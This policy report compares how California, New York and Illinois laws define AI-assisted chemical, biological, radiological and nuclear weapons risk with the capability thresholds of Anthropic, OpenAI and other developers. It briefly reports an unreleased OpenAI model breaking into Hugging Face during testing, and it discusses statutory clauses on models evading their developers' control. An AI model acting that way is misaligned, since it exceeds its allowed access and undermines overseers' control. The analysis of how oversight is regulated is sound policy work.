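# How statutory definitions of AI weapons harm compare with developers' own chemical and biological capability thresholds

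## The statutory definitions and the companies they cover

California, New York and Illinois have each passed a law on the most powerful AI models. All three laws list, among a few other dangers, the risk that a model could help someone make or release a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear (CBRN) weapon. Some developers, including Anthropic and OpenAI, had their own rules on this danger before any of the three legislatures acted. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy and OpenAI's Preparedness Framework each set levels of chemical and biological capability at which a model needs stronger protection. Developers must now report publicly on a risk that the state has defined, but they start with definitions and tests that they made for their own policies and that may not match the law.

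### Thresholds, uplift, baselines and evaluations

A capability threshold is a level of model ability, chosen by the developer, at which the developer's policy calls for stronger safeguards or a stronger argument that the model is safe. A model can cross a threshold without anyone being harmed, because the threshold describes what the model could do, not what people have done with it.

Uplift is how much better someone does at a task with the model than with a stated set of other resources, called the baseline. Suppose people with a search engine complete 25% of the steps in a test task, and a similar group with the model completes 40%. The uplift is 15 percentage points, or a factor of 1.6. If the first group also had a good textbook and a tutor, it might also reach 40%, and the same model would provide no uplift over that baseline. A claim about uplift therefore means little unless the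 baseline is known.

An evaluation is a test that a developer or an outside group runs to estimate what a model can do. Some evaluations are sets of questions with known answers. Others measure uplift directly by comparing people who work with the model to people who work without it.

In *SB 53* (2025), a bill analysis for California's legislators, the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection described an MIT classroom exercise in which students spent an hour finding out whether chatbots could help untrained people towards a pandemic-capable pathogen. The chatbots gave a good deal of help, and the committee took this as a sign that models could lower the barriers to sensitive knowledge. But the committee reported no comparison group that tried the same task without chatbots, so the exercise is much weaker evidence of how much the chatbots added than of what they would output.

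### California's definition, clause by clause

Senate Bill 53 (SB 53), formally the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, became law on 29 September 2025 as Chapter 138 of that year's statutes, according to LegiScan's *CA SB53* (2025). Almost all of its provisions depend on the term "catastrophic risk". AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025), a copy of the law in an archive of AI laws, gives the full definition.

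The definition of catastrophic risk starts with a "foreseeable and material risk", so a developer can find one before any attack has happened, even in a model it has not yet released. The Legislature did not set a probability for "foreseeable" or "material", so a company that estimates a one-in-a-thousand chance per year of a model-assisted attack cannot tell from the text whether that risk is material.

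The risk must come from the developer's "development, storage, use, or deployment" of a frontier model, which is much broader than public release. "Storage" seems to cover theft of a model's weights (the trained numbers that make up the model), and "use" covers what the company does with the model internally.

The next element of the definition is that one of these activities will "materially contribute" to harm. Contribution is a weaker link than causation, so a model that helped can still count even though the person who builds and releases the weapon is the main cause of the deaths. The statute does not specify how much help is material.

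The harm must also be large enough: either more than 50 people die or suffer serious injuries, or property damage and losses exceed $1 billion. Deaths and serious injuries are counted together, so an attack that seriously injures 51 people and kills nobody is large enough. Property can be intangible, but the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection noted that a fall in the value of a company's shares does not count. All of the harm must arise from a single incident. Ten attacks that each seriously injure ten people would not qualify as a catastrophic risk, even if one model clearly helped with all ten, unless someone could show that they were one incident.

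Finally, the incident must involve the model doing at least one of three things: providing "expert-level assistance in the creation or release of" a CBRN weapon; acting without meaningful human oversight in a way that amounts to a cyberattack or a serious crime such as murder or theft; or evading the control of its developer or user. The weapons item has no condition about human oversight, so it applies even when a person requests every piece of help. The statute does not define "expert-level", which matters because developers often base their own thresholds on help to novices.

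SB 53's definition of catastrophic risk requires both a minimum level of harm, set at 50 casualties or $1 billion in damage, and one of the listed kinds of conduct. The words "arising from a single incident involving a frontier model" tie the two together. A common summary misreads the definition as a flat list, in which 50 casualties, $1 billion in damage or help with a weapon would each be enough. Expert-level help with a chemical weapon is not a catastrophic risk under SB 53 if the worst foreseeable result is twenty injuries and little property damage. A faulty model that contributes to a $2 billion blackout is not one either if there is no cyberattack, crime or loss of control. *Illinois Joins Growing State Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI*, a Latham & Watkins note on the later Illinois act, correctly restates the shared definition with both requirements.

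The Assembly committee's synopsis also has an error, though in the other direction. It describes catastrophic risks as those that would result in more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage, omitting serious injuries and the whole list of conduct. The same analysis gives the full definition a page later.

### What the definition leaves out

The exclusion that matters most for weapons covers risks from information in a model's output that is "publicly accessible in a substantially similar form" from a source other than a foundation model. The statute defines a foundation model as one trained on broad data, designed for general output and adaptable to many tasks. A developer therefore cannot cite a rival's chatbot as proof that the information was already public.

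In effect, this gives the statute a rough baseline of whatever anyone can find without a foundation model. A model might collect facts from forty freely available papers, put them in order and correct the mistakes, producing a synthesis that may exist nowhere else even though every fact in it is public. The phrase "substantially similar form" suggests that the exclusion does not apply to such a synthesis, because its form differs from that of a scattered set of papers. That seems the better reading, but the statute has no test for how similar the forms must be. The exclusion also covers only "information". Much of what a knowledgeable assistant provides is a response to one person's particular difficulty, and it is hard to say what the publicly accessible equivalent would be.

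Two other exclusions have less bearing on weapons. The first excludes risks from lawful activity of the federal government. The second excludes harm that a model causes in combination with other software, if the model did not materially contribute to the harm. This second exclusion adds little because the definition already requires material contribution.

### Who has to comply, and with what

The Legislature defined the covered companies by training compute and revenue, not by what their models can do. A "frontier model" is a foundation model trained with more than 10^26 computing operations, including later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. A "frontier developer" is anyone who has trained such a model or begun to. A "large frontier developer" is one that, together with its affiliates, had gross revenues above $500 million in the preceding calendar year. Anthropic and OpenAI are both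 large frontier developers.

A model can therefore pose the danger that the definition describes and still fall outside the law. The Legislature acknowledged in its findings that models from smaller companies, or models behind the frontier, may pose significant catastrophic risk in future and that more legislation may then be needed. SB 53 also leaves out systems built for one scientific purpose without general output, because they are not foundation models. It would not cover the drug-design system that the committee's analysis cited to support its concern about chemical weapons. In a 2022 experiment, researchers turned that system towards toxic compounds and got 40,000 candidates in six hours.

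California's Department of Technology must recommend updates every year, starting by 1 January 2027, to the definitions of frontier model, frontier developer and large frontier developer. Only the Legislature can adopt these updates, as the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* notes. The requirement does not cover the definition of catastrophic risk.

A large frontier developer must write, publish and follow a "frontier AI framework" that describes how it assesses and manages catastrophic risk, including the capability thresholds it sets. It must review the framework at least once a year and publish any material change, with a justification, within 30 days. When it deploys a new or substantially modified frontier model, it must publish a transparency report that summarises its assessments of catastrophic risk, their results and the role of outside evaluators. It must also send the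 state's Office of Emergency Services regular summaries, by default every three months, of any assessment of risk from its internal use of models. Frontier developers below the revenue threshold must publish a shorter transparency report, without the risk assessments. All frontier developers must report "critical safety incidents", which include actual harm from a catastrophic risk, and none may make materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk. The law also protects employees who report certain dangers, and the attorney general can seek civil penalties.

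None of this requires a company to hold back a model that poses a catastrophic risk. The Assembly committee called the approach "very light-touch" and noted that the bill sets no particular standards for the disclosures.

### New York and Illinois

New York's legislature passed the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act in 2025, using the term "critical harm". Amendments of March 2026 replaced that term. The amending bill, the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, replaces the entire earlier article with one that adopts California's definition of catastrophic risk, along with its exclusions, computing threshold and revenue threshold. The definition matches California's word for word, except for how the numbers are written. The new article takes effect on 1 January 2027. It applies only to models developed, deployed or operated at least partly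 in New York, and it exempts accredited universities in the state when they do academic research on AI.

Illinois followed with SB 315, which Governor JB Pritzker signed on 6 July 2026 (WTTW News, *Pritzker Signs Landmark AI Regulation Bill That Aims to Mitigate Risks*, 2026). The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine, in *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026), called its definition "virtually identical" to those of California and New York. On weapons, the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* is identical to both, with the same "expert-level assistance" and "creation or release" wording, the same four kinds of weapon and the same exclusion for public information.

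The three laws differ in how they work and when they take effect. Illinois has the most staggered start. Its act takes effect at the beginning of 2027, but the requirements to publish a framework and undergo annual independent audits begin a year later. The other two states do not require such audits.

| | California (SB 53) | New York (amended RAISE Act) | Illinois (SB 315) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Framework duty begins | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | 1 January 2028 |
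| Agency that receives reports | Office of Emergency Services | A new office in the Department of Financial Services | Emergency Management Agency and Office of Homeland Security, with the attorney general |
| Deadline for reporting a critical safety incident | 15 days from discovery | 72 hours from determining, or having good reason to believe, that one has occurred | 72 hours from having good reason to believe that one has occurred |
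| Disclosure statement that large developers must file in order to operate | None | Every two years | Every year, from 1 January 2027 |

All three states shorten the deadline to 24 hours when an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury. New York also requires slightly more of the framework. A developer there must describe "in detail" how it "handles" each topic, while California and Illinois require only a description of how it "approaches" each one. A strict regulator could use that difference to require more of developers, and New York's new office has the power to write rules.

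California, New York and Illinois use the same statutory definition for CBRN weapons. A developer that works out what "expert-level assistance" means under California's law can apply that reading in the other two states, at least until a court or agency in one of the three interprets the words differently.

### The European wording

The European Union's AI Act uses another concept, "systemic risk". In *General Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024), the European Commission explained it as the risk of large-scale harm from the most advanced models, or from others with an equivalent impact, and gave the lowering of barriers to chemical or biological weapons development as an example. The Safety and Security chapter of the Commission's voluntary *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) gives more detail. Companies can use the Code to show that they comply with the Act. The Commission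 says the chapter is relevant only to the small number of providers whose models carry systemic risk. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, considers the chapter the clearest account so far of how the EU expects developers to test and secure such models.

Providers that follow the Code must always assess four specified risks, including CBRN. The Code describes this as the risk of enabling CBRN attacks or accidents, including by significantly lowering the barriers to entry for malicious actors. It sets no casualty or monetary threshold. Scale matters only as part of the general concept of systemic risk, which also specifies no number of victims.

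An assessor would need different evidence under the two texts. Under the European text, the assessor would need something close to an uplift measurement, because a barrier can only be called lower relative to an earlier baseline, which the assessor has to choose. Under the American text, the assessor would have to judge the standard of the help and, separately, the size of the disaster that could follow. The European text also covers accidents, while the American clause requires a weapon.

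### Federal preemption up to December 2026

A federal law could override the state definitions, but Congress had not passed one by early December 2026. On 2 December, Keith (2026) reported in *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* that states were still moving ahead without comprehensive federal legislation.

Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) lists three attempts by the executive branch to override state AI laws, none of them a statute. Executive Order 14365 of December 2025 directed the attorney general to form a task force to challenge those laws. A White House framework of March 2026 proposed a "minimally burdensome national standard" for Congress to enact. In July the Federal Trade Commission voted to seek comment on a proposed policy statement under which federal rules would displace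 conflicting state laws such as Colorado's AI Act. The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a civil liberties group, argues that neither the president nor the commission has the power to override state laws.

The FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925) is the bill that most directly affects SB 53 and its two successors. Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced it on 23 July. It covers developers that train models above 10^26 operations, the same threshold the states use. As introduced, it would stop states from placing "new substantive obligations" on developers for risk disclosure, outside audits or incident reporting, which make up most of the three state laws. On 19 November Trahan released an outline that changes this clause to "floor preemption", which would preserve state laws that are more protective than the federal one, as Broadband Breakfast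 reported in *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). She had not released the full text by the end of that month. Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026), in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, cite a Politico report that Obernolte had not agreed to the changes and that Trahan might go ahead without him. Democrats take control of both chambers in January 2027, when New York's definition also takes effect.

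## The chemical and biological thresholds developers set for themselves

By December 2025, twelve companies had published voluntary policies on severe risks from their AI models, and nine had set capability thresholds, according to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025). METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, introduced the idea in 2023, and Anthropic published the first such policy that September. Help with biological weapons is among the dangers these policies most often cover. Each company words its own threshold, so a model that crosses one company's threshold may not cross another's.

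### From threat model to safeguards

The steps are easiest to follow in version 2.2 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025), which applied from May 2025 until February 2026.

Anthropic began with threat models, which describe who might misuse an AI model, how they would do it, what harm would follow, and what stops them now (the bottleneck). If many people with a science degree could find the money for a weapon but lack the knowledge to make one, knowledge is the bottleneck, and an AI model that supplies it would be the concern. Anthropic then set the threshold by describing what a model would have to be able to do, and for whom, before the risk rose meaningfully.

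A model needed full testing if it was "notably more capable" than the last one fully tested. In practice this meant a fourfold increase in effective compute (a measure that combines computing power and algorithmic improvements) or six months of accumulated improvements. The testers had to assume that attackers could steal the model or get around its refusals, so they tested versions without the usual safety mechanisms. They also had to consider what a realistic attacker could add, such as further training and expert prompting.

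The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, the employee in charge of carrying out the policy, had to decide whether the evidence showed that the model was far enough below the threshold. If it did not, Anthropic would act as though the model had crossed it. The company expected that it could be in this position for a long time, with models that were not demonstrably close to the threshold but that it could not show were far enough below it.

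Anthropic could still release a model that had crossed a threshold, as long as the stronger safeguards were in place. It promised that if it could not put them in place, and no stopgap gave the same assurance, it would replace the model with a less capable one, or delete the model's weights if the problem was security. The threshold therefore did not limit how capable a model Anthropic could build.

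### Anthropic's CBRN-3 threshold and the ASL-3 safeguards

Anthropic's main weapons threshold in 2025 was CBRN-3. The policy's summary describes it as the ability to "significantly help individuals or groups with basic technical backgrounds" to create or obtain CBRN weapons and deploy them. The example of such a background is an undergraduate STEM degree.

In an appendix, Anthropic explains that it would compare what potential attackers could achieve with full access to the model to what they could achieve using "2023-level online resources". In both cases, it assumed that the attackers had funding and up to a year, but no specialised expertise at the start. These assumptions remove money and time as obstacles, so the attackers mainly lack knowledge and skill, which a chatbot might provide.

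The fixed date matters because small yearly gains add up. Suppose each year's models raise novices' success rate on some test by 5 percentage points over the year before. If Anthropic compared every model with the previous year's tools, no model would add more than 5 points, but against a 2023 baseline, the models of 2027 would add 20. Anthropic chose the fixed date because it wanted to know how much risk the current generations of models were creating in total. It also conceded that the comparison is hard to make in practice; volunteers in a test today can't be given the internet as it was in 2023.

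In the summary, the model has to help people create or obtain a weapon and also deploy it, but in the appendix, help with any one of obtaining, producing or deploying a weapon is enough. Anthropic also admitted it was uncertain how to choose a specific threshold. It kept a confidential list of capabilities that would lead it to add protections, and planned to share the list with government AI safety institutes and the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body. There are good reasons to keep such a list secret, but it means the public wording was only part of the threshold Anthropic used.

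CBRN-3 is a capability level, and ASL-3 (AI Safety Level 3) is the set of safeguards that Anthropic required for a model at that level. The two are easy to confuse, partly because Anthropic used "ASL" for both models and safeguards until October 2024.

The ASL-3 deployment safeguards address misuse. They required Anthropic to build several layers of defence, fix any jailbreak (a trick that gets around a model's refusals) quickly, and show through adversarial testing that realistic attackers were highly unlikely to get seriously dangerous help consistently. The ASL-3 security safeguards address theft of the model's weights by criminals, terrorist groups, corporate spies and ordinary insiders. Anthropic expected the security work to need roughly 5–10% of its employees.

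ASL-3 does not cover states that target Anthropic specifically, because the CBRN-3 threat model concerns large numbers of people who lack expertise. A state weapons programme already has experts, so a model at this level should not add much to what it can do. In May 2025 Anthropic used a similar argument to exclude insiders with deeper access to its systems. It thought novices were much more likely to get an unguarded model through a universal jailbreak than through theft.

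In March 2025, Anthropic added a higher threshold, CBRN-4, for models that could substantially help "moderately resourced state programs" with expert teams develop weapons. Its working definition was a model that could bring a team with the skills of newly qualified PhD biologists close to the level of a world-class, state-backed bioweapons team. The definition refers only to biology, although the threshold's name covers chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Anthropic expected CBRN-4 to require ASL-4 safeguards but had not yet worked out what those would be.

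### CB-1 and CB-2

Version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), which took effect on 8 July 2026, has one threshold for "non-novel" chemical and biological weapons and another for "novel" ones. Anthropic calls these thresholds CB-1 and CB-2 elsewhere, but not in the policy. It rewrote the whole policy in February 2026 and has revised it several times since.

CB-1 is a revised version of CBRN-3. Both concern help given to individuals or groups with basic technical backgrounds, such as a STEM degree, but CB-1 covers only chemical and biological weapons with "serious potential for catastrophic damages". A model that could help novices only with weapons suited to small attacks would have met the wording of CBRN-3 but would not meet CB-1. CB-1 also omits the comparison with 2023 and the assumptions about funding and time.

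Anthropic does not put a number on "catastrophic damages". Elsewhere in the policy, it uses "catastrophic risk" for the most severe harms, such as existential threats or the destabilisation of global systems. If that meaning applied to CB-1, it is hard to see how any chemical weapon could qualify, so Anthropic presumably means less severe harm here.

CB-2 is more specific. A model crosses it if it can "functionally substitute for the scarce human expertise" that is now the main barrier to developing new weapons. Anthropic explains this with a scenario in which a well-resourced team uses the model to design and deploy a new weapon. Without the model, the team would have had to recruit one of a small number of world-leading specialists. Footnotes fill in most of the terms:

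| Term in CB-2 | Anthropic's explanation |
|---|---|
| A well-resourced team | For example, one with millions of dollars and support from recent PhDs from top international programmes |
| A small number of specialists | For example, hundreds |
| What the team would need "otherwise" | For example, in a world with only the best AI models of 2023 |
| Potential for catastrophic harm | Consequences comparable to or worse than those of COVID-19 |

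Anthropic (2026) adopted this wording in May 2026, when it revised the threshold "to better track the threat model of concern". The revised threshold covers help to any team that a realistic attacker could put together, whereas CBRN-4 covered help to a state programme. The model must also replace a person the team could not have done without, rather than just speed up existing work.

Anthropic's thresholds no longer cover radiological and nuclear weapons. Version 3.0 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the February rewrite, already covered only chemical and biological weapons, and Anthropic gives no reason in the policy for the change.

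Anthropic still uses "ASL-3" as the name for protections it has in place, but it no longer defines future levels, because it found that a fixed list of controls for models that do not exist yet was "overly rigid". It now prefers to describe the argument a developer should be able to make about the risk. The policy therefore has no ASL-4 for CB-2 to trigger, and the safeguards Anthropic had expected to define for CBRN-4 never became one of its requirements.

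Anthropic now separates its own plans for each threshold from its recommendations for the whole industry. For CB-1, it plans to maintain or improve its ASL-3 protections, which include classifiers (smaller models that screen requests and answers), controls on who can get exemptions, and rewards for people who report jailbreaks. For CB-2, it plans protections that are at least as strong and cover a wider range of uses. Its industry recommendation goes further, saying that a developer at CB-2 should be able to argue convincingly that using or stealing the model will not make even well-funded attackers significantly more likely to cause a catastrophe. Anthropic thinks this would probably require security at around level 4 on a scale by the research organisation RAND, and it does not commit to meeting that standard unilaterally.

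The consequences of crossing a weapons threshold are also weaker than they were. The 2026 policy commits Anthropic to delaying development or deployment in some cases, for instance when it has a clear lead over its competitors, but only for "highly capable" models, which it defines as those that cross its threshold for automating AI research. A model could cross both CB-1 and CB-2 without triggering any of these commitments, though Anthropic writes that it would "strongly consider" a pause in other cases. The 2025 policy's requirements were not absolute either, since Anthropic could lower them if a competitor passed a threshold without equivalent safeguards.

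### OpenAI's High and Critical levels

Version 2 of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, dated 15 April 2025, sorts dangerous capabilities into three "Tracked Categories": biological and chemical capability, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. Each category has two levels, High and Critical.

OpenAI tracks a danger only if it meets five criteria. The path to harm must be plausible, and OpenAI must be able to measure the relevant capability. The harm must be severe, and it must be either immediate or impossible to remedy once it has begun. It must also be "net new", meaning that the same people could not already have caused it, at that scale or cost, with tools such as those available in 2021.

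OpenAI defines severe harm as the death or grave injury of thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. This is far above the state laws' thresholds of 50 casualties or $1 billion. OpenAI set a high threshold so that the worst risks would get attention in proportion to their size, and it says its other safety work covers many smaller harms.

A model reaches OpenAI's High threshold in biology and chemistry if it gives "meaningful counterfactual assistance" to novices that enables them to create known biological or chemical threats. "Counterfactual" means help that the novices would not have had with unlimited access to the tools of 2021. "Novice" is a little misleading, because OpenAI uses it for anyone with a basic relevant technical background, which in practice is close to Anthropic's STEM graduate. OpenAI is concerned that non-state groups would commit terrorism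 more often, using existing types of weapons.

The High threshold does not specify how many novices the model has to enable. AI Lab Watch's *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a critical commentary on the April 2025 version, objects that it could be 0.01% of them or 100%. If a million people with the right background used a model, 0.01% would be a hundred people who could newly make a weapon, and 100% would be all million. Most readers would call either result dangerous, but a company that tests a few dozen volunteers would have almost no chance of detecting the smaller one. Anthropic's CB-1 does not specify how many people the model has to enable either.

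A model can reach Critical in two ways. It could enable an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat, comparable to an agent in the most serious class of the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention. Or, once connected to suitable equipment, it could complete the whole process of making a biological threat without human help, whether or not the threat is new. OpenAI notes that if the ability to create new threats of this kind spread, it could cause millions of deaths.

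If a model reaches the High level, OpenAI must have security controls during development and strong safeguards against misuse before it releases the model to outsiders. If a model reaches the Critical level, OpenAI must halt further development until it has specified adequate safeguards. An internal Safety Advisory Group reviews the threat models and recommends safeguards. OpenAI's leadership can accept or reject these recommendations, and a board committee oversees the decisions.

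OpenAI promises safeguards against both chemical and biological threats, but it prioritizes biological tests and uses them as the indicators for the whole category. Its reason is that biological weapons could do more damage. As a result, a model much stronger in chemistry than in biology might cross the threshold without these tests detecting it.

OpenAI too has reduced the role of nuclear and radiological weapons in its framework. The beta version, published in December 2023, had a single tracked category for chemical, biological, nuclear and radiological threats. Since April 2025 nuclear and radiological capability has been a "Research Category", which means that OpenAI studies it but sets no High or Critical level. If a model showed such a capability, OpenAI would heighten safeguards in consultation with the US government. OpenAI mentions the difficulty of handling classified information,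 which may be part of the reason it treats these weapons separately.

The April 2025 framework may not last much longer. In May 2026 OpenAI (2026) still called it "the foundation" of its approach to the most serious risks, when it published a separate document on its legal duties. On 18 August it announced a rewrite. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, traced the decision to two events, neither of which concerned biology or chemistry. OpenAI had concluded that its upcoming model Astra might have reached the Critical level for cybersecurity, and one of its unreleased models had broken into the AI platform Hugging Face during testing.

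OpenAI kept using the existing framework after the announcement. OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, published on 1 September, placed Astra at Critical for cybersecurity under the framework's current threshold. A Russian news report of 24 September, *OpenAI предложила правила внешнего аудита безопасности своих моделей* (2026), described OpenAI's plans for outside audits, which had the same three categories as before. Four days later, OpenAI wrote in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* that it was still working on a framework for the safety arguments it wants to require before training runs. No published replacement for the April 2025 version is known, although OpenAI could have changed the wording in the last months of 2026.

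### Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft, Amazon and xAI

METR quotes the thresholds of other large developers as of December 2025. The table covers Google DeepMind, Meta and Microsoft, and some of the wording may have changed since then.

| | Who gets help | Compared with | Weapons | Scale of harm | What follows |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google DeepMind, "uplift level 1" | Actors with low to medium resources | A baseline without generative AI | All four CBRN types | Additional expected harm "at severe scale" | Mitigations, with conditions for halting deployment and development |
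| Meta, three "outcomes" | Low- and moderate-skill groups for known weapons; high-skill groups for the most damaging or new ones | What is possible without the model, since it must "uniquely enable" the attack to reach the top level | Chemical and biological for known medium-impact weapons; biological only above that | Scenarios that could be catastrophic | A stop to development if Meta cannot mitigate a critical risk |
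| Microsoft, High | People with a STEM education for known weapons; PhD-level experts for new ones | No fixed date, but a model that gives only public information is Low | All four CBRN types | No figure | The level informs mitigations and release, with conditions for halting deployment and development |
| Microsoft, Critical | Low-skilled people for known weapons; experts for highly dangerous new ones | As for High | All four CBRN types | No figure | As for High |

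Google DeepMind's threshold is unusual because it refers to expected harm, which is the probability of an attack multiplied by its size. If a model raised the yearly chance of an attack that would kill 10,000 people from 0.1% to 0.3%, the additional expected harm would be 0.2% of 10,000, or 20 deaths a year. The wording doesn't make clear whether this crosses the threshold, because "severe" could refer to the possible attack or to the average of 20 deaths a year, which is much less severe.

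Meta's top level requires that a model "uniquely enable" an attack. Read literally, this excludes a model if another tool could enable the same attack. Meta defines its lower levels by how much uplift the model provides, so a model that helps can meet them without being unique.

A model crosses Amazon's threshold if it could guide malicious actors in developing CBRN weapons, in which case Amazon promises "appropriate safeguards". xAI puts CBRN weapons under malicious use and sets quantitative thresholds and metrics. METR singles out xAI and Magic, a smaller developer of coding models, for emphasizing benchmark scores heavily, which most of the other companies do not do. Outsiders can check a definite score, but a threshold based on it can only be as good as the benchmark. Amazon and xAI both have conditions for halting a release, but METR does not list either among the companies with conditions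 for halting development.

None of the weapons thresholds that METR quotes for Google DeepMind, Meta and Microsoft includes a casualty figure. Among the developers' policies, Magic's comes closest to the wording of the state laws. Its biological weapons threshold covers "expert-level guidance", while the statutes refer to "expert-level assistance". Magic specifies that this guidance would have to enable a non-expert to make a pandemic agent or an expert to make a new biological threat.

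### Where the thresholds agree and differ

Most of these companies worry about the same two situations, though they word them differently. In one, someone with a little scientific training makes a weapon that already exists. In the other, people with substantial expertise or resources make something new and possibly much worse. Anthropic, OpenAI, Meta and Microsoft all address both.

Different policies can classify the same model differently. Suppose a model gives people with undergraduate science degrees a lot of help with a known chemical weapon that could kill a few dozen people. Microsoft would rate the model High. It would also be High under the wording of OpenAI's threshold, although OpenAI could object that a few dozen deaths fall well short of its definition of severe harm. At Anthropic, the model would have crossed CBRN-3 in 2025, but it probably would not cross CB-1, because the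 weapon is not catastrophic enough. If the weapon were radiological, the model would still be High at Microsoft, but it would cross no threshold at Anthropic and would fall under a category that has no levels at OpenAI.

Anthropic's and OpenAI's thresholds mostly miss a model that helps only PhD-level experts, and only with known weapons. Their lower levels cover people with basic training, and their upper levels cover new weapons, apart from OpenAI's rule for models that can do everything alone. Microsoft places such a model only at its Medium level, and Meta covers only the case where a well-resourced and highly skilled group produces a high-impact biological weapon. Many experts seem to need less help with known weapons than other people do, so a model adds less to the danger they pose. But a PhD in a related field does not make someone a weapons specialist, and such people might still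 have a lot to learn from a model.

OpenAI's baseline is the tools of 2021, Google DeepMind's is a world without generative AI, and the baseline for Anthropic's CB-2 is a world with the best AI models of 2023. Help that a 2023 chatbot could already give would therefore count towards OpenAI's threshold but not towards CB-2. This difference probably matters little for the models of 2026, which are far more capable than those of 2023. CB-1's lack of a stated baseline matters more, because the result could depend on whether Anthropic's testers let the comparison group use recent AI tools.

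The companies also don't define the most important quantity, which is how much a model has to help. Anthropic asks whether a model "significantly" helps, OpenAI whether its assistance is "meaningful", and Microsoft whether there is "meaningful uplift". Anthropic's footnotes to CB-2 are the most serious attempt to define the other terms, but someone still has to judge whether a model really replaces a specialist. At Anthropic and OpenAI, company executives make the final decision.

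The largest practical difference may be in what each developer must do after that decision. If a model reached the top biological level, OpenAI would have to stop development until it had specified adequate safeguards, and Meta would have to stop if it could not mitigate the risk. Anthropic could continue development, but it would have to extend its existing protections and explain its reasoning in a public risk report.

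## The case that the laws adopted industry practice

Anthropic endorsed SB 53 on 8 September 2025, five days before the state Senate's final vote. Anthropic (2025) wrote in its announcement that the bill would "formalize practices that Anthropic and many other frontier AI companies already follow". It cited its own Responsible Scaling Policy and its system cards, the reports it publishes with new models, and named Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Microsoft as companies with similar approaches. On this view, the Legislature required what the leading companies were already doing about severe risks.

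Anthropic wanted a law because of competition. Safety testing costs money and can delay a release, so a company that does it voluntarily may fall behind one that doesn't. Anthropic warned that companies with increasingly powerful models could face growing incentives to cut back their safety and disclosure programmes, and it expected a shared legal duty to let companies compete on equal terms. This argument seems right for disclosure, but the law did not prevent voluntary rules from loosening. In February 2026, when SB 53 was already in force, Anthropic rewrote its policy and weakened the consequences of crossing a weapons threshold.

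Senator Scott Wiener, who wrote SB 53, made the same claim about its origins. His office's press release, *WHAT THEY ARE SAYING*, named Meta, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic as companies that had promised to test their models and establish safety protocols, and said that the bill "codifies these voluntary commitments". Encode AI (2025), an advocacy group that co-sponsored the bill, had used nearly the same words about the same four companies in July. In an interview, *Scott Wiener on his fight to make Big Tech disclose AI's dangers*, Wiener also said that the industry should not be trusted "to regulate itself or make voluntary commitments". This is consistent with his office's claim, since he could approve of what the companies promised and still doubt that they would do it.

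At least one critic describes the law similarly. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) grants that SB 53 makes developers legally accountable to their own commitments. The group objects that California has no systematic way to check whether they comply.

Governor Gavin Newsom's announcement of the law is weaker evidence for this view. *Governor Newsom signs SB 53, advancing California’s world-leading artificial intelligence industry* (California Governor's Office, 2025) credits an expert report that Newsom had commissioned and does not claim that the law codified company policies. It does highlight the duty on large developers to describe how they incorporate national standards, international standards, and "industry-consensus best practices". The Legislature therefore referred to industry practice in the text of the law, but did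 not list the practices it meant.

Anthropic was the only frontier developer on the list of supporters that the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection printed in September. OpenAI warned Newsom in a letter that the bill would create duplicative and burdensome requirements across state, federal and international rules, according to Industry Insider — California. A company can object to overlapping regulation and still do most of what the bill requires, so the letter doesn't refute Anthropic's description. But the claim that the bill matched the whole industry's practice comes from one company and the bill's sponsors.

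### From company policies to the bill

If the supporters are right, the practice should be traceable from the companies to the statute. The usual account starts with company policies in 2023, then moves to an international pledge in 2024 and a California expert report in 2025. The evidence of borrowing is thin at the start of this sequence but much stronger towards the end.

By the end of 2023, Anthropic and OpenAI had both published policies that contained thresholds, assessments and the mitigations that follow. SB 53 requires large developers to describe these same elements. The close resemblance doesn't prove that legislators worked from these policies. The committee does not discuss them in its own commentary on the bill, and its September analysis mentions the Responsible Scaling Policy only in Anthropic's letter of support.

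In May 2024, sixteen AI companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at a summit in Seoul. They promised to publish frameworks with thresholds for severe risks, and to explain how they would assess their models and reduce the risks. This pledge is the closest precedent for SB 53's framework requirement, because both require a public document and let each company choose its thresholds.

The legislative record contains some sign of the pledge. According to the Assembly committee's July analysis, the July 2025 bill included a finding that developers had "already voluntarily committed to creating safety and security protocols" and to releasing the results of risk assessments. This probably refers at least partly to the Seoul pledge, but neither the finding nor the committee's commentary mentions the summit. The finding could also refer to promises that seven companies made at the White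 House in July 2023. Wiener had already used the term "safety and security protocol" in SB 1047, the broader bill that Newsom vetoed in 2024.

After the veto, Newsom convened the Joint California Policy Working Group on AI Frontier Models, made up of academics and other experts, which published its final report in June 2025. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #63* calls SB 53 an attempt to codify the group's recommendations, whereas Wiener's office gave a different origin. Both accounts can be true if the group based its advice on company practice, but it did so only partly. The group also based its case for transparency on bad behavior in other industries, citing tobacco companies that concealed what they knew about lung cancer and energy companies whose internal documents predicted harms.

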